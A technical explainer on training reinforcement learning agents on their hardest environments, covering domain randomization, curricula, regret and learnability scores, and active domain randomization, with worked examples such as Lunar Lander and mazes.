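# Training Agents on the Environments They Currently Find Hardest: Learned Environment Sampling, Curricula and Teacher-Student Training

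## Environment parameters and uniform sampling

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error from a numerical reward. Real machines are slow to practise on and easy to break, so engineers often train agents in simulation. They vary the simulated task between attempts, for example by increasing friction or weakening a motor. The numbers that define one variant of a task are its environment parameters. Engineers usually draw these at random, with equal probability across a fixed range. In a line of research that took shape in the late 2010s, a second learner, or sometimes just a rule, instead looks for the variants that the agent currently handles badly and trains the agent on them more often. Developers of language models now choose training problems in much the same way.

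### One task, many engines

The small *Lunar Lander* task from Gymnasium, a public library of test tasks, illustrates most of the vocabulary. A spacecraft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and must land on a pad. At every time step the agent receives the state, which consists of eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt, one for the rate of rotation, and one for each of the two legs, recording whether it touches the ground. The agent then picks one of four actions: fire the main engine, fire the left steering engine, fire the right one, or do nothing. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. In practice it is a neural network, and training changes its weights, written θ.

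An episode is one attempt at landing. It ends when the lander crashes, leaves the screen sideways or comes to rest. A rollout is the record of an episode's states and actions, and the return is the sum of its rewards. The lander gains reward for nearing the pad and slowing down, and loses some for tilting. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, and each frame of main-engine burn subtracts 0.3. At the end of the episode, a safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. A return of 200 counts as a solution. Learning algorithms usually discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

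*Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) turned this single task into a family of tasks by varying the strength of the main engine from 8 to 20 in the simulator's units, where the default is 13. Landing is harder with a weaker engine, and below 7.5 no policy can land at all if everything else stays the same. An agent trained only at 13 failed toward the weak end of the range. The eight numbers of the state don't include the engine's strength, so an agent can discover it only from how the craft responds after a burn.

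### The reality gap and domain randomization

A policy that does well in a simulator may fail on a real robot, a mismatch roboticists call the reality gap. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos et al., 2021) attributes the gap to physical effects that the simulator omits, badly estimated parameters and the approximations of numerical solvers. For example, simulators often underestimate friction, so motor commands that work in simulation are too weak to get the real robot moving. Training can make the gap worse, because the agent learns by trial and error to exploit any quirk of the simulator that increases its reward.

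The usual answer is domain randomization, which means training on many imperfect simulations instead of perfecting one. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector on simulated images of scenes with random, unrealistic textures. They hoped that, with enough variety in training, the real world would look like one more variation. The detector located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres.

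The same method works for physics. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target while varying 95 parameters, including masses, friction, damping and the delay between actions. On the real arm, a simple network trained without randomization failed in all 10 trials. The same kind of network trained with randomization succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, and a network with memory, which can infer the current physics from recent events, succeeded in 89% of 28. These samples are small, but the difference between 0% and 67% is unlikely to be due to luck. The choice of parameters to vary also mattered a good deal. When the researchers held the delay between actions fixed during training, the memory network's success rate fell from 89% to 29%.

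Randomizing the simulator makes training take longer. OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) describes a robot hand that turns an object to one target orientation after another. The policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience without randomization, and about 100 years to reach the same performance in the fully randomized simulator. But on the physical hand, the policy trained without randomization reached a median of 0 consecutive targets, while the one trained with full randomization reached 13.

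Domain randomization has since become the standard way to make simulation-trained robot policies robust, according to *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026). However, no parameter value can make up for a mechanism that the simulator lacks, such as the twisting of a cable, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) points out.

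### The objective, and what it leaves open

Write ξ for the environment parameters and J(θ, ξ) for the expected return of policy θ in environment ξ. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes J for one fixed ξ. Domain randomization maximizes the average over a distribution p:

J(θ) = E[ J(θ, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p.

For the lander, ξ is a single number, the engine strength, and p might be the uniform distribution on [8, 20]. Each training iteration draws an engine strength from p, builds the simulator with it, runs the current policy for one episode, and uses the rollout to adjust θ so that high returns become more likely.

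Drawing the environment parameters and adjusting the agent are separate steps in this loop. Mehta and colleagues treat the agent's learning algorithm as a black box that another algorithm could replace with minor changes. The *Physical AI* monograph accordingly treats choosing p as a data design problem.

Changing the sampling distribution, however, changes what the agent optimizes. If half of the episodes use weak engines, the agent maximizes an average weighted toward weak engines, even if the lander will later meet all strengths equally often. This would do no harm if one policy network could fly every engine as well as a specialist would, because any distribution covering the whole range would then have the same optimum, and the sampler would affect only how fast training reaches it. In practice, networks are finite and often lack the memory to tell one engine from another, so getting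 better with some engines may make them worse with others.

### Average case and worst case

Suppose one lander policy scores 260 at every engine strength above 11 and 60 below it, while another scores 200 everywhere. Over the uniform range the first averages 0.75 × 260 + 0.25 × 60 = 210, which beats the second policy's 200, but on the weakest quarter of engines it scores 140 points lower. A designer who can accept losing some landers should prefer the first policy, but should prefer the second if the lander carries a crew.

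The strict worst-case aim is to maximize the minimum of J(θ, ξ) over all ξ. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) uses a softer version, conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst given percentage of environments. The algorithm draws a batch of environments, runs one episode in each, and updates the policy only on the episodes with the lowest returns, such as the worst 10%. Doing this from the first step made learning unstable because the agent had few good attempts to learn from, so the algorithm trains on all episodes for the first few iterations. In tests on a simulated one-legged hopper, policies trained at a single body mass fell over at slightly different masses, whereas the policy trained on the worst 10% of episodes stayed up across the tested range with almost no loss of performance.

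Optimising for the worst case is not always better than optimising the average. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied a textbook control problem in which the designer estimates the system from data. Averaging over a well-chosen distribution attains the best possible rate of improvement as data accumulate. Worst-case control can be overly conservative, but does better when data are scarce and the estimates crude. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026) found that a pessimistic objective generally did worst on a simulated pushing task, behind both the average and an optimistic one. That controller plans by sampling actions and does not train a policy, so the result applies only loosely to policy training, but it counts against the assumption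 that pessimism improves robustness.

The two aims call for different samplers. For a good average, the natural choice is to draw each environment as often as the agent will meet it. For a good worst case, the sampler should look for environments with low returns, but it also needs a way to avoid impossible tasks. If the lander's range reached down to 6, a sampler that looked only for low returns would end up choosing engines with which no policy can land. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes the same failure with mazes, where an adversary trained to minimize the agent's reward puts goals out of reach.

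### For and against uniform sampling

Dennis and colleagues connect uniform sampling to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, the rule of treating all cases alike when there are no grounds for favouring one. Uniform sampling is a respectable default because it takes one line of code, needs no data from the real machine, and adds no second learner that could fail. It also makes the average return during training an unbiased estimate of the current policy's performance across the range. If a sampler chooses some environments more often than others, that estimate needs a correction.

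Uniform sampling leaves almost nothing to tune except the range, which someone has to pick. He and Xu (2026) find in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* that ranges are still chosen largely by trial and error. A range that is too narrow may exclude real-world conditions. Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026) note in *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* that too wide a range destabilizes training and tends to yield overly cautious policies.

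Uniform sampling also produces quite different training sets depending on the scale used. Peng and colleagues varied joint damping from 0.2 to 20 times its default, sampling uniformly on a logarithmic scale. This puts 35% of samples below the default, compared with 4% on a linear scale.

The main objection to uniform sampling is that it wastes episodes on easy environments. Every policy that Mehta and colleagues tested could land with engines stronger than 12, including the one trained only at 13, yet two thirds of the episodes fall between 12 and 20. The hard range from 8 to 11 gets (11 − 8) / (20 − 8) = 25%. Even if the agent learned only from hard episodes, uniform sampling would need just four times as many episodes as a sampler that drew only from that range. With a single parameter, an engineer could simply train for longer.

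Uniform sampling produces hard environments less often as the number of parameters grows. Another task used by Mehta and colleagues, a simulated arm with four joints, has eight parameters. If an episode is useful only when all eight fall in their hard quarter, and the draws are independent, the share of useful episodes is 0.25⁸ = 1/65,536, or about 0.0015%. Mehta and colleagues trained for a million time steps with at most 100 steps per episode, which makes 10,000 episodes if each runs to the limit. Such a run would contain 0.15 useful episodes on average, and about six runs in seven would contain none.

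This arithmetic describes an extreme case. At the other extreme, a single parameter in its hard quarter is enough to make the task hard, so 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%, of uniform draws are hard and a learned sampler has nothing to correct. Real tasks presumably lie somewhere between, and their position determines how much a learned sampler can help. The number of parameters alone is a poor guide, because random draws estimate an average about as well in eighty dimensions as in eight, given the same spread of returns. However, they miss the corners of the parameter space, which matters if the agent will have to operate there. Mehta and colleagues report that uniform sampling failed on weak engines and on a held-out arm with very low torque, but experiments are needed to determine whether a learned sampler reliably does better.

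### Samplers, teachers and two confusing names

A sampler chooses which environment the agent trains on next. The simplest sampler is uniform. A curriculum is a sequence or changing distribution of training tasks. It can follow a fixed schedule, such as lowering engine strength from 20 to 8 over a million steps, or respond to the agent's results. When a sampler responds to the agent's results, researchers often call it the teacher and the agent the student.

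Two methods from 2019 share the abbreviation ADR. Active domain randomization, from Mehta and colleagues, trains a sampler with rewards from a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes behaviour in a randomized environment from behaviour at the default settings. Automatic domain randomization, from *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), widens the parameter ranges as the agent improves. *ADEPT*, a system for training robot arms and hands (Lee, Yin and colleagues, 2026), uses "ADR" alone to mean the automatic method, as do He and Xu.

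In robotics, "teacher" also often means a network trained with information that only a simulator can provide, such as the exact shape of the ground ahead of a walking robot. The student network learns to copy the teacher's actions using ordinary sensors. A teacher that selects tasks, by contrast, never demonstrates actions. *ADEPT* uses both arrangements. Automatic domain randomization makes the practice tasks harder as success improves, partly by raising gravity from zero to its normal value. The network that Lee and colleagues call the teacher supplies target actions to a student that works from cameras and, on one of the two robots, touch.

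## Measuring how hard an environment is for the current agent

A sampler that favours hard environments needs to score each environment's difficulty. Difficulty depends on the agent as well as the environment, so the score has to come from the current policy's results, and it changes as the agent learns. Uniform sampling is equivalent to giving every environment the same score, as *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) notes. Active domain randomization takes its score from its discriminator. Most other methods compute a score from returns, but they differ in which environments they favour.

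Five invented environments illustrate the disagreement. In each, an episode either succeeds, with a return of 1, or fails, with a return of 0, so the expected return J(θ, ξ) is the agent's success rate p. The best success rate that any policy could reach is q. The agent has nearly mastered A, half learned B and barely started learning C. D is impossible. E is pure luck, like guessing which of several boxes holds a prize, and no policy can succeed more than 40% of the time.

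| Environment | Success rate now (p) | Best achievable (q) | Earlier success rate | Failure rate (1 − p) | Regret (q − p) | Learnability p(1 − p) | Absolute learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.50 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
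| E | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

### Low return

The simplest score is the negative expected return, −J(θ, ξ). It requires only a few rollouts in each environment and suits a designer who cares about the worst case. When returns are 0 or 1, it gives the same ranking as the failure rate, so environment D, where the agent can learn nothing, scores highest.

Choosing tasks by low return can also fail when most of the tasks are solvable. *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) tested a rule that chose tasks more often the more the agent failed at them. In one experiment, the agent had to steer a point mass through a gate to a goal. After a million training steps, it earned a mean reward of 0.01 under this rule, compared with 0.36 when it drew tasks at random. In a second experiment, with small grid puzzles, the figures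 were 0.01 and 0.64. The paper's own method reached 0.84 and 0.76 on the same tasks, so impossible tasks can't explain the failure. More likely, the agent succeeded too rarely to learn.

### Regret and its estimates

Regret is the best achievable return minus the current one:

Regret(θ, ξ) = max over θ′ of J(θ′, ξ) − J(θ, ξ)

D and E both score 0, because no policy could do better there than the agent does now. Regret picks C, at 0.95.

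Regret is the usual target in unsupervised environment design, in which a teacher generates or selects environments for a student. Dennis and colleagues proved that a policy that minimizes its largest regret succeeds wherever success is possible, under two assumptions. Every outcome must be clearly a success or a failure, with a larger gap in reward between the two classes than within either, and some single policy must succeed wherever success is possible. Maximizing the worst return gives no such guarantee, because one impossible environment fixes the worst return at failure whatever the policy does elsewhere.

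Computing regret requires the best achievable return, which a program can work out for a small maze but hardly for a walking robot. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, add that high regret doesn't guarantee useful practice. In C, for example, nineteen out of twenty episodes fail. They also point out that some regret never goes away. Suppose two mazes look identical from the start but have their exits on opposite sides, and the agent has time to try only one side. A policy specialised for one maze scores 1 in it, but a single policy for both averages 0.5, so its average regret stays at 0.5 however long it trains.

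Practical methods therefore estimate regret. Dennis and colleagues train a second agent, called the antagonist, in the same environments, let both agents make several attempts, and compute:

regret ≈ highest return of the second agent − mean return of the first agent

This requires training another agent, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how capable that agent is. If it can't solve C either, C scores 0, just like D.

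Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, do without the second agent. They rely on the critic, a network that many learning algorithms already train alongside the policy. Its output V(s) is a prediction of the return still to come from state s. Their maximum Monte Carlo score compares this prediction with R_max, the highest return that the agent has so far achieved in the environment, and averages over the T steps of an episode:

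MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ ( R_max − V(sₜ) )

Positive value loss uses the critic's errors instead. The error at one step is the reward plus the new prediction, minus the old prediction:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ , 0 )

The inner sum adds the errors from step t onward, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ per step, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The maximum discards negative sums, so only outcomes better than predicted count. Jiang and colleagues call this estimate highly biased because it measures the agent against predictions for its own, possibly poor, policy. Maximum Monte Carlo removes some of that bias by using a return the agent actually achieved.

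Neither formula equals regret, even with a perfect critic. Suppose an episode has a single decision and the critic predicts the success probability p exactly. A success then exceeds the prediction by 1 − p and happens with probability p, so positive value loss averages p(1 − p), which is the learnability score. Maximum Monte Carlo gives 1 − p once the agent has succeeded. It therefore ranks E (0.60), where success is pure luck, above B (0.50), because one lucky guess sets R_max to 1. Using the second agent's highest return causes the same problem. In eight attempts at E, that agent succeeds at least once 98% of the time, and the estimated regret is then about 0.6 when the true regret is 0.

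Real critics also make mistakes, and Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that in practice both scores track the agent's success rate rather than its regret. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, object that in a hard environment the agent should mostly do worse than the critic predicts, and positive value loss ignores those cases, while maximum Monte Carlo misses any environment in which the agent has yet to get a high return. Their alternative, maximised negative advantage, gives an environment a high score if the agent reaches a state from which the critic predicts success and then fails, because the agent could presumably have done better. But a critic that is too optimistic will then give high scores to impossible environments, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero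 wherever the agent has never succeeded.

### Learnability

Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's current success rate. It is zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds, and highest, at 0.25, when it succeeds half the time. Computing it requires only p, with no optimal policy, critic or record of past results. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability instead of the two critic-based scores.

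Rutherford and colleagues explain the formula as the chance of improvement times the room for improvement. When a task gives a reward only for success, the agent gets a useful example with probability p and can still gain at most 1 − p. Learnability is highest in B. A and C have the same score, 0.0475, because the agent has nineteen times as much to gain in C but succeeds there one-nineteenth as often.

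Tzannetos and colleagues derive a slightly more general score, p(q − p), from two simple models of learning. In the first, each task is a single choice between two actions. The good action reaches the goal with probability q and the other never does. For each task the agent stores two numbers, its preferences for the two actions, and it picks the good action with a probability π that depends on the difference between them. It learns by REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely. A failure earns nothing and leaves the preferences alone. A success raises the preference for the good action by η(1 − π), where η is the learning rate, and lowers the other by the same amount. The step is small when π is close to 1, since the agent then has little left to correct. Successes occur with probability p = qπ, so the preferences move toward their ideal values by an expected total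 of

2η · p · (1 − p/q)

When q = 1, this is learnability times a constant. When tasks have different ceilings, it differs from p(q − p) by a factor of 1/q, so the two expressions can rank the tasks differently.

The result concerns movement in the agent's preferences, whereas a designer wants a higher success rate. With q = 1 and small steps, the expected gain in success rate is about 2ηp²(1 − p)². This also peaks at one half but falls away faster than learnability. C's learnability is 19% of B's, but its expected gain in success rate is less than 4% of B's.

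In the second model, the agent stores its success rates directly. After a success at a task it closes a fraction a of the gap between p and q, and after a failure a smaller fraction b. The expected gain is

a · p(q − p) + b · (1 − p)(q − p)

If b = 0, so that the agent learns only from successes, this reduces to p(q − p) times a constant. With q = 1, the best success rate to train at is then one half. It drops to one third when b is a quarter of a, and to zero when b is half of a, which means the agent would do best to practise on environments where it never succeeds. The case for learnability thus depends on the agent learning much less from failures than from successes. That is plausible for a maze that gives reward only at the exit, but less so for the lunar lander, where the agent gains or loses reward at every step and even a crash carries information about which burns helped.

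Both models also assume that practice at one task leaves the others unchanged, which is rarely true of a neural network.

The score p(q − p) would correctly give E zero. But q is generally unknown, so Tzannetos and colleagues set it to 1 for every task, which reduces their score to learnability. They acknowledge that this may work badly where even the best policy succeeds less than half the time, as in E. Their sampler draws each task with probability proportional to exp(c × score), and values of c from 10 to 30 worked well in their tests. With c = 20 and the five environments here, B would get 54% of the episodes and E, a game of chance, would get 44%. If the score used the true values of q, B would get 95% and E less than 1%.

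### Graded rewards

A success rate is no use when returns vary continuously, as they do for the lander. Tzannetos and colleagues instead rescale the critic's predictions to between 0 and 1 and use them in place of p. Monette and colleagues start from the fact that p(1 − p) is the variance of a return that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and variance is also defined for any other kind of return. If an agent sometimes does well in an environment and sometimes badly, it can imitate its better attempts.

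Variance alone misled them, however. In several domains, environments in which the agent did very poorly had highly variable returns. A lander that crashes every time, for instance, may burn a little fuel first or a lot. They therefore multiply the standard deviation of the returns by a bell curve:

score(ξ) = σ_ξ · N( μ_ξ ; μ, σ² )

Here μ_ξ and σ_ξ are the mean and standard deviation of the returns in environment ξ, while μ and σ² are the mean and variance of those means across all the environments in the current collection. The bell curve N lowers the score of any environment whose mean return is far from the overall average. "Intermediate difficulty" now means typical difficulty for the collection, which is risky if most of the collection is much too hard.

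Monette and colleagues restrict the score to deterministic environments, in which the same actions always give the same result, so all the variation in returns comes from the agent's choices. In E the variation comes from the environment, and the variance alone doesn't show whether the agent or the environment caused it.

### Learning progress

Instead of inferring from the success rate where the agent ought to improve, a sampler can look at where it has been improving. Absolute learning progress is the size of the recent change in performance:

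ALP(ξ) = | J(θ_now, ξ) − J(θ_earlier, ξ) |

Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, describe learning progress as the slope of the learning curve. They take its absolute value because a falling score means that the agent is forgetting a task and should practise it again. Using the absolute value improved almost all of their algorithms on a decimal addition test. In the example, learning progress picks B, at 0.20. D and E score 0, and calculating this doesn't require knowing what is achievable there, which is an advantage over learnability. *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments* (2019) reports that a teacher based on this score could guide agents even when a large proportion of the tasks were unfeasible.

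The score requires an earlier result to compare with. When parameters vary continuously, the agent almost never meets exactly the same environment twice, so *Self-Paced Absolute Learning Progress as a Regularized Approach to Curriculum Learning* (2023) uses the reward from the nearest parameter setting the agent has already tried.

Past progress is an imperfect guide to future progress. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) considers two tasks, the first of which makes the second easier to learn. At the start, the agent fails at both, so both show zero progress and the sampler spends half of the training on the harder task without benefit. Later, the agent has almost mastered the first task but still improves at it slightly, while the second still shows no progress, so the sampler keeps choosing the first. Similarly, C's progress of 0.01 is no higher than A's, although the agent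 may be about to improve quickly at C and has nearly mastered A.

Even a perfect forecast of progress on each task would not always identify the best task to train on next. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, list three conditions under which it would: the tasks matter equally, training on one has no immediate effect on the others, and it doesn't change what the agent can learn later. Curricula are useful largely because training on an easy task can prepare the agent for a hard one, which violates the last two conditions. The same limitation applies to regret and learnability, which also measure each environment separately.

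Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, measure progress by how much the agent's network changes. They collect a rollout in the environment, make a trial update from θ_old to θ_new, and compute

S(ξ) = (1/α) · ‖θ_new − θ_old‖²

where α is the step size and the double bars denote the length of the change. The justification is a first-order approximation. If the update follows the gradient of the expected return exactly, the resulting improvement is roughly the squared length of the change divided by α. The method needs no second visit to the environment, and on a set of unfamiliar mazes it scored 96.4%, against 80.8% for the strongest competitor. But an update from one rollout follows the true gradient only on average, and the randomness around that average makes the squared length larger. A lucky guess in E would also move the network, so the score probably shares learnability's weakness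 for games of chance.

### Noisy estimates

The table uses true success rates, but a sampler has to estimate them from a limited number of rollouts, and the errors are large. If the agent succeeds on C 5% of the time, it has a 0.95⁸ = 66% chance of failing all eight rollouts, which would make C look the same as the impossible D. Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to environments that the agent has never solved, so their rule would discard C in those cases. Seeing at least one success with 95% probability would take 59 rollouts.

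At p = 0.5, the standard error with eight rollouts is √(0.25/8), or about 0.18. An error of this size has fairly little effect on learnability because the curve is flat near the top. If the sampler measures B's success rate as 0.32 or 0.68 instead of 0.50, the score drops only from 0.25 to 0.22.

Noise affects learning progress much more, because progress is the difference between two noisy numbers. With eight rollouts at each of the two times, the standard error of B's progress is 0.24, larger than its true progress of 0.20. Taking the absolute value also turns every error into apparent progress. The agent's true score on E never changes, yet the average scores from two sets of eight rollouts there differ by 0.19 on average, almost as much as B's true progress. Reducing the standard error for B to 0.05 would take about 184 rollouts at each time. Matiisen and colleagues smooth the noise with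 a moving average, or fit a straight line through the most recent scores and use its slope.

*SPADE* (2026), a system in which one model designs environments for another, describes a related problem with one of the scores it tests. That score is the absolute difference between the agent's success rate in an environment and its recent average for the same skill. If the average is 0.5, environments the agent always solves and environments it never solves both score 0.5, though neither kind provides a training signal. The score also cannot distinguish a real change from sampling noise.

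More rollouts are the direct remedy, but how long they take depends on the simulator. At its default settings, the procedure of Rutherford and colleagues runs the policy for 2,000 steps in each of 5,000 random environments whenever it refreshes its scores, for a total of ten million steps. This is practical because their simulators run thousands of environments in parallel on graphics processors. For Tzannetos and colleagues, measuring success rates by rollout raised the total for their point-mass task from 1 million steps to 17.4 million. Using the critic's prediction instead required no extra steps, but lowered the final mean reward from 0.84 to 0.71 on that task and from 0.76 to 0.71 on the grid puzzles.

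A sampler can also use information from similar environments. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* assumes that regret varies smoothly, so that a small edit to a high-regret environment usually produces another high-regret environment. This assumption is reasonable for the lander, where engines of strength 9.0 and 9.1 behave almost alike, but less safe for mazes. Mead and colleagues describe mazes with a key and a locked door, in which the door usually acts as another wall. If the door blocks the only route to the goal, however, the agent has to find the key first, so moving a single object can turn an easy maze into a hard one.

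### Stale scores

A score describes the policy that produced it, so it goes out of date as the policy changes. Suppose the sampler measures B at p = 0.50 and the agent then improves to 0.95 through practice elsewhere. B's learnability has fallen from 0.25 to 0.05, but the stored score is still 0.25. Pooling old and new rollouts is the way to reduce noise that takes the least compute, but it makes estimates more out of date. If B's success rate is now 0.50 but half of its rollouts date from when the rate was 0.30, the estimate will centre on 0.40.

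The sampler tends to correct scores that are too high, because it soon returns to those environments and measures them again, but it may never correct scores that are too low. If the agent fails eight times in C and C gets a score of zero, a sampler that strictly follows the scores will not visit C again, even after practice in B has taught the agent what it needs for C.

*Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) deals with this by reserving a share ρ of the draws for environments that the agent has not visited lately:

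P(i) = (1 − ρ) · P_score(i) + ρ · (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ)

Here c is the number of episodes so far and Cᵢ is the episode at which the agent last trained in environment i. If the agent last trained in three environments 100, 300 and 600 episodes ago, they receive 10%, 30% and 60% of the reserved draws. An environment with a score of zero therefore becomes more likely to be drawn the longer the agent goes without training in it.

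## Active domain randomization: a sampler rewarded by a discriminator

Active domain randomization runs the same policy in an environment that the sampler proposes and in the reference environment, which is the simulator at its default parameters. The sampler gets more reward the more confidently a discriminator recognises the proposed environment from the agent's behaviour. Mehta and colleagues reason that an agent that behaves unusually in an environment probably has trouble there. They designed the method for simulators with many interacting parameters, where engineers rarely know in advance which settings are hard.

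The sampler is also a reinforcement learner. Mehta's master's thesis, *On Learning and Generalization in Unstructured Task Spaces* (2020), explains this choice by comparing it with Bayesian optimization, a standard way to find good settings in few trials when each trial takes a lot of time or computation. Bayesian optimization assumes that a setting gives about the same result each time. During training, however, the most useful environment changes as the agent improves, measurements are noisy, and a bad update can harm everything that follows. Optimizing the whole sequence of environments at once would avoid the changing target, but each trial would require training an agent from scratch.

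### One round of training

The method starts from an untrained agent, a simulator, a range for each parameter and the default parameters. Each round then has five steps:

1. The sampler consists of several small networks, which Mehta and colleagues call particles. Each particle proposes an environment. The lander experiments used 10 particles and the others 15.
2. The agent runs an episode in each proposed environment. For every such episode, the same policy also runs one in the reference environment.
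3. The agent learns from the randomized episodes only, using the ordinary reward of the task.
4. The discriminator scores the randomized episodes, and the particles learn from these scores.
5. The discriminator trains on both sets of episodes.

The reward for a particle is

r = log D( y | τ )

where τ is the rollout in the proposed environment, y is the label "randomized", and D is the probability that the discriminator gives to that label.

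Suppose three particles propose engine strengths of 12.5, 17 and 9, and the discriminator gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. The rewards are the logarithms of these probabilities: −0.69, −0.11 and −0.01. A probability of 0.5 is no better than chance, so at 12.5 the agent flies much as it does at the default strength of 13. The reward can't rise above 0, and the logarithm flattens as it gets close. Moving from 12.5 to 17 raises the reward by 0.59, but moving from 17 to 9 raises it by less than 0.1. The reward therefore strongly favours leaving environments where behaviour looks normal, but only slightly favours the most unusual environment over a fairly unusual one.

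The agent trains on all three episodes, including the one at 12.5, because the scores affect only later proposals. If practice makes its flying at strength 9 look more normal, the discriminator's probability there should fall, and the particles should move elsewhere. The discriminator always scores episodes before it trains on them, presumably so that memorisation can't affect its scores.

An appendix to the 2019 paper adds that the discriminator scores individual transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, rather than a whole rollout. The program averages these scores over the rollout, so brief events have little effect. If nine transitions out of ten look ordinary and get 0.5, while one engine burn gets 0.99, the average is 0.55 and its logarithm is −0.60, only slightly above the −0.69 for a guess of 0.5. A crash at the end of a long episode would hardly change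 the score by itself. Failure can still raise the score if a struggling agent spends many steps in states it seldom visits at the default setting, such as falling fast or tilting steeply.

### How the particles search

A particle moves through the parameter space. Its state is the current parameter setting, with each parameter rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and its action is a change of at most 0.05, which for the lander is 0.6 units of engine strength. After every 50 steps the particle restarts from a random point. Even a particle that always took the largest allowed step toward the weakest engine would need 10 steps on average to reach it, so if each step yields a proposal, about a fifth of its proposals would be spread over the range.

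Mehta and colleagues train the particles with Stein variational policy gradient, an existing method for training a group of policies to earn high rewards without becoming copies of one another. With φᵢ for the weights of particle i, the update is

φᵢ ← φᵢ + (ε/N) Σⱼ [ k(φⱼ, φᵢ) ∇J(φⱼ) + α ∇_φⱼ k(φⱼ, φᵢ) ]

Here N is the number of particles, ε the step size and J(φⱼ) the expected reward of particle j. The kernel k measures how similar two particles are, from 1 for identical weights down to almost 0 for very different ones. The term with ∇J moves each particle in the direction that would raise its own reward and that of similar particles. The term with the gradient of k pushes particles apart, and the temperature α sets its strength. The 2019 paper prints that gradient with respect to φᵢ, which would pull the particles together and is presumably a misprint. The thesis has the form given here.

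Take two particles with a single weight each, at 0 and 1, and let k be exp(−d²), where d is the distance between them. Then k is 0.37. Suppose the reward gradient is 0.2 for the particle at 0 and 1.0 for the one at 1. With α = 0.5 and before multiplying by the step size, the particle at 0 gets

(0.2 + 0.37 × 1.0)/2 − 0.5 × 0.74/2 = 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10

and the particle at 1 gets 0.54 + 0.18 = 0.72. Both move toward higher reward, but the distance between them grows. With α = 2, the particle at 0 would get −0.45 and move away from higher reward. Mehta and colleagues used α = 10, though the number says little by itself, because the effect depends on the size of the rewards and the weights.

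The repulsion acts on the particles' weights and only indirectly on the environments they propose, so two different networks could both propose an engine strength of 9. The random restarts and the randomness in each particle's actions also help keep the environments varied.

### The experiments

Mehta and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. For the lander task, they used a version with two continuous engine controls instead of four discrete actions.

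| Task | Parameters | Training range | Hard test | Position of the default setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | Main-engine strength | 8 to 20 | 8 to 11 | 13, inside the range |
| Puck pusher | Friction and damping of the puck | 0.67 to 1 × default | 0.5 to 0.67 × default | The easiest corner |
| Arm reacher | Damping and maximum torque of four joints | Damping 0.3 to 2 × default, torque 1 to 4 × default | Damping 0.2 × default, default torque | Inside the damping range, at the lowest torque |

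Each method trained five agents per task, for up to a million steps each in randomized environments. Five random starts per agent gave 25 trials per evaluation point. The paper describes these trials as independent, but one bad training run affects all five of that agent's trials, so a comparison between methods rests on about five independent observations.

Before building the sampler, Mehta and colleagues checked whether favouring hard environments would help. They trained agents with engine strengths drawn uniformly from 8 to 11 and tested them on strengths from 8 to 20. These agents landed successfully at more strengths than agents trained uniformly on the full range, even though they had never trained on strengths above 11. Any sampler that favours weak engines would therefore probably do well on this task, however it finds them.

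Active domain randomization did almost as well as training on this hand-picked range. Its agents made significant progress with engine strengths from 8 to 11, whereas agents trained with uniform sampling or at 13 alone did not. At the default strength, once its agents reached the 200 points that count as a solution, their average score stayed above 200, while agents trained with uniform sampling solved the task less consistently.

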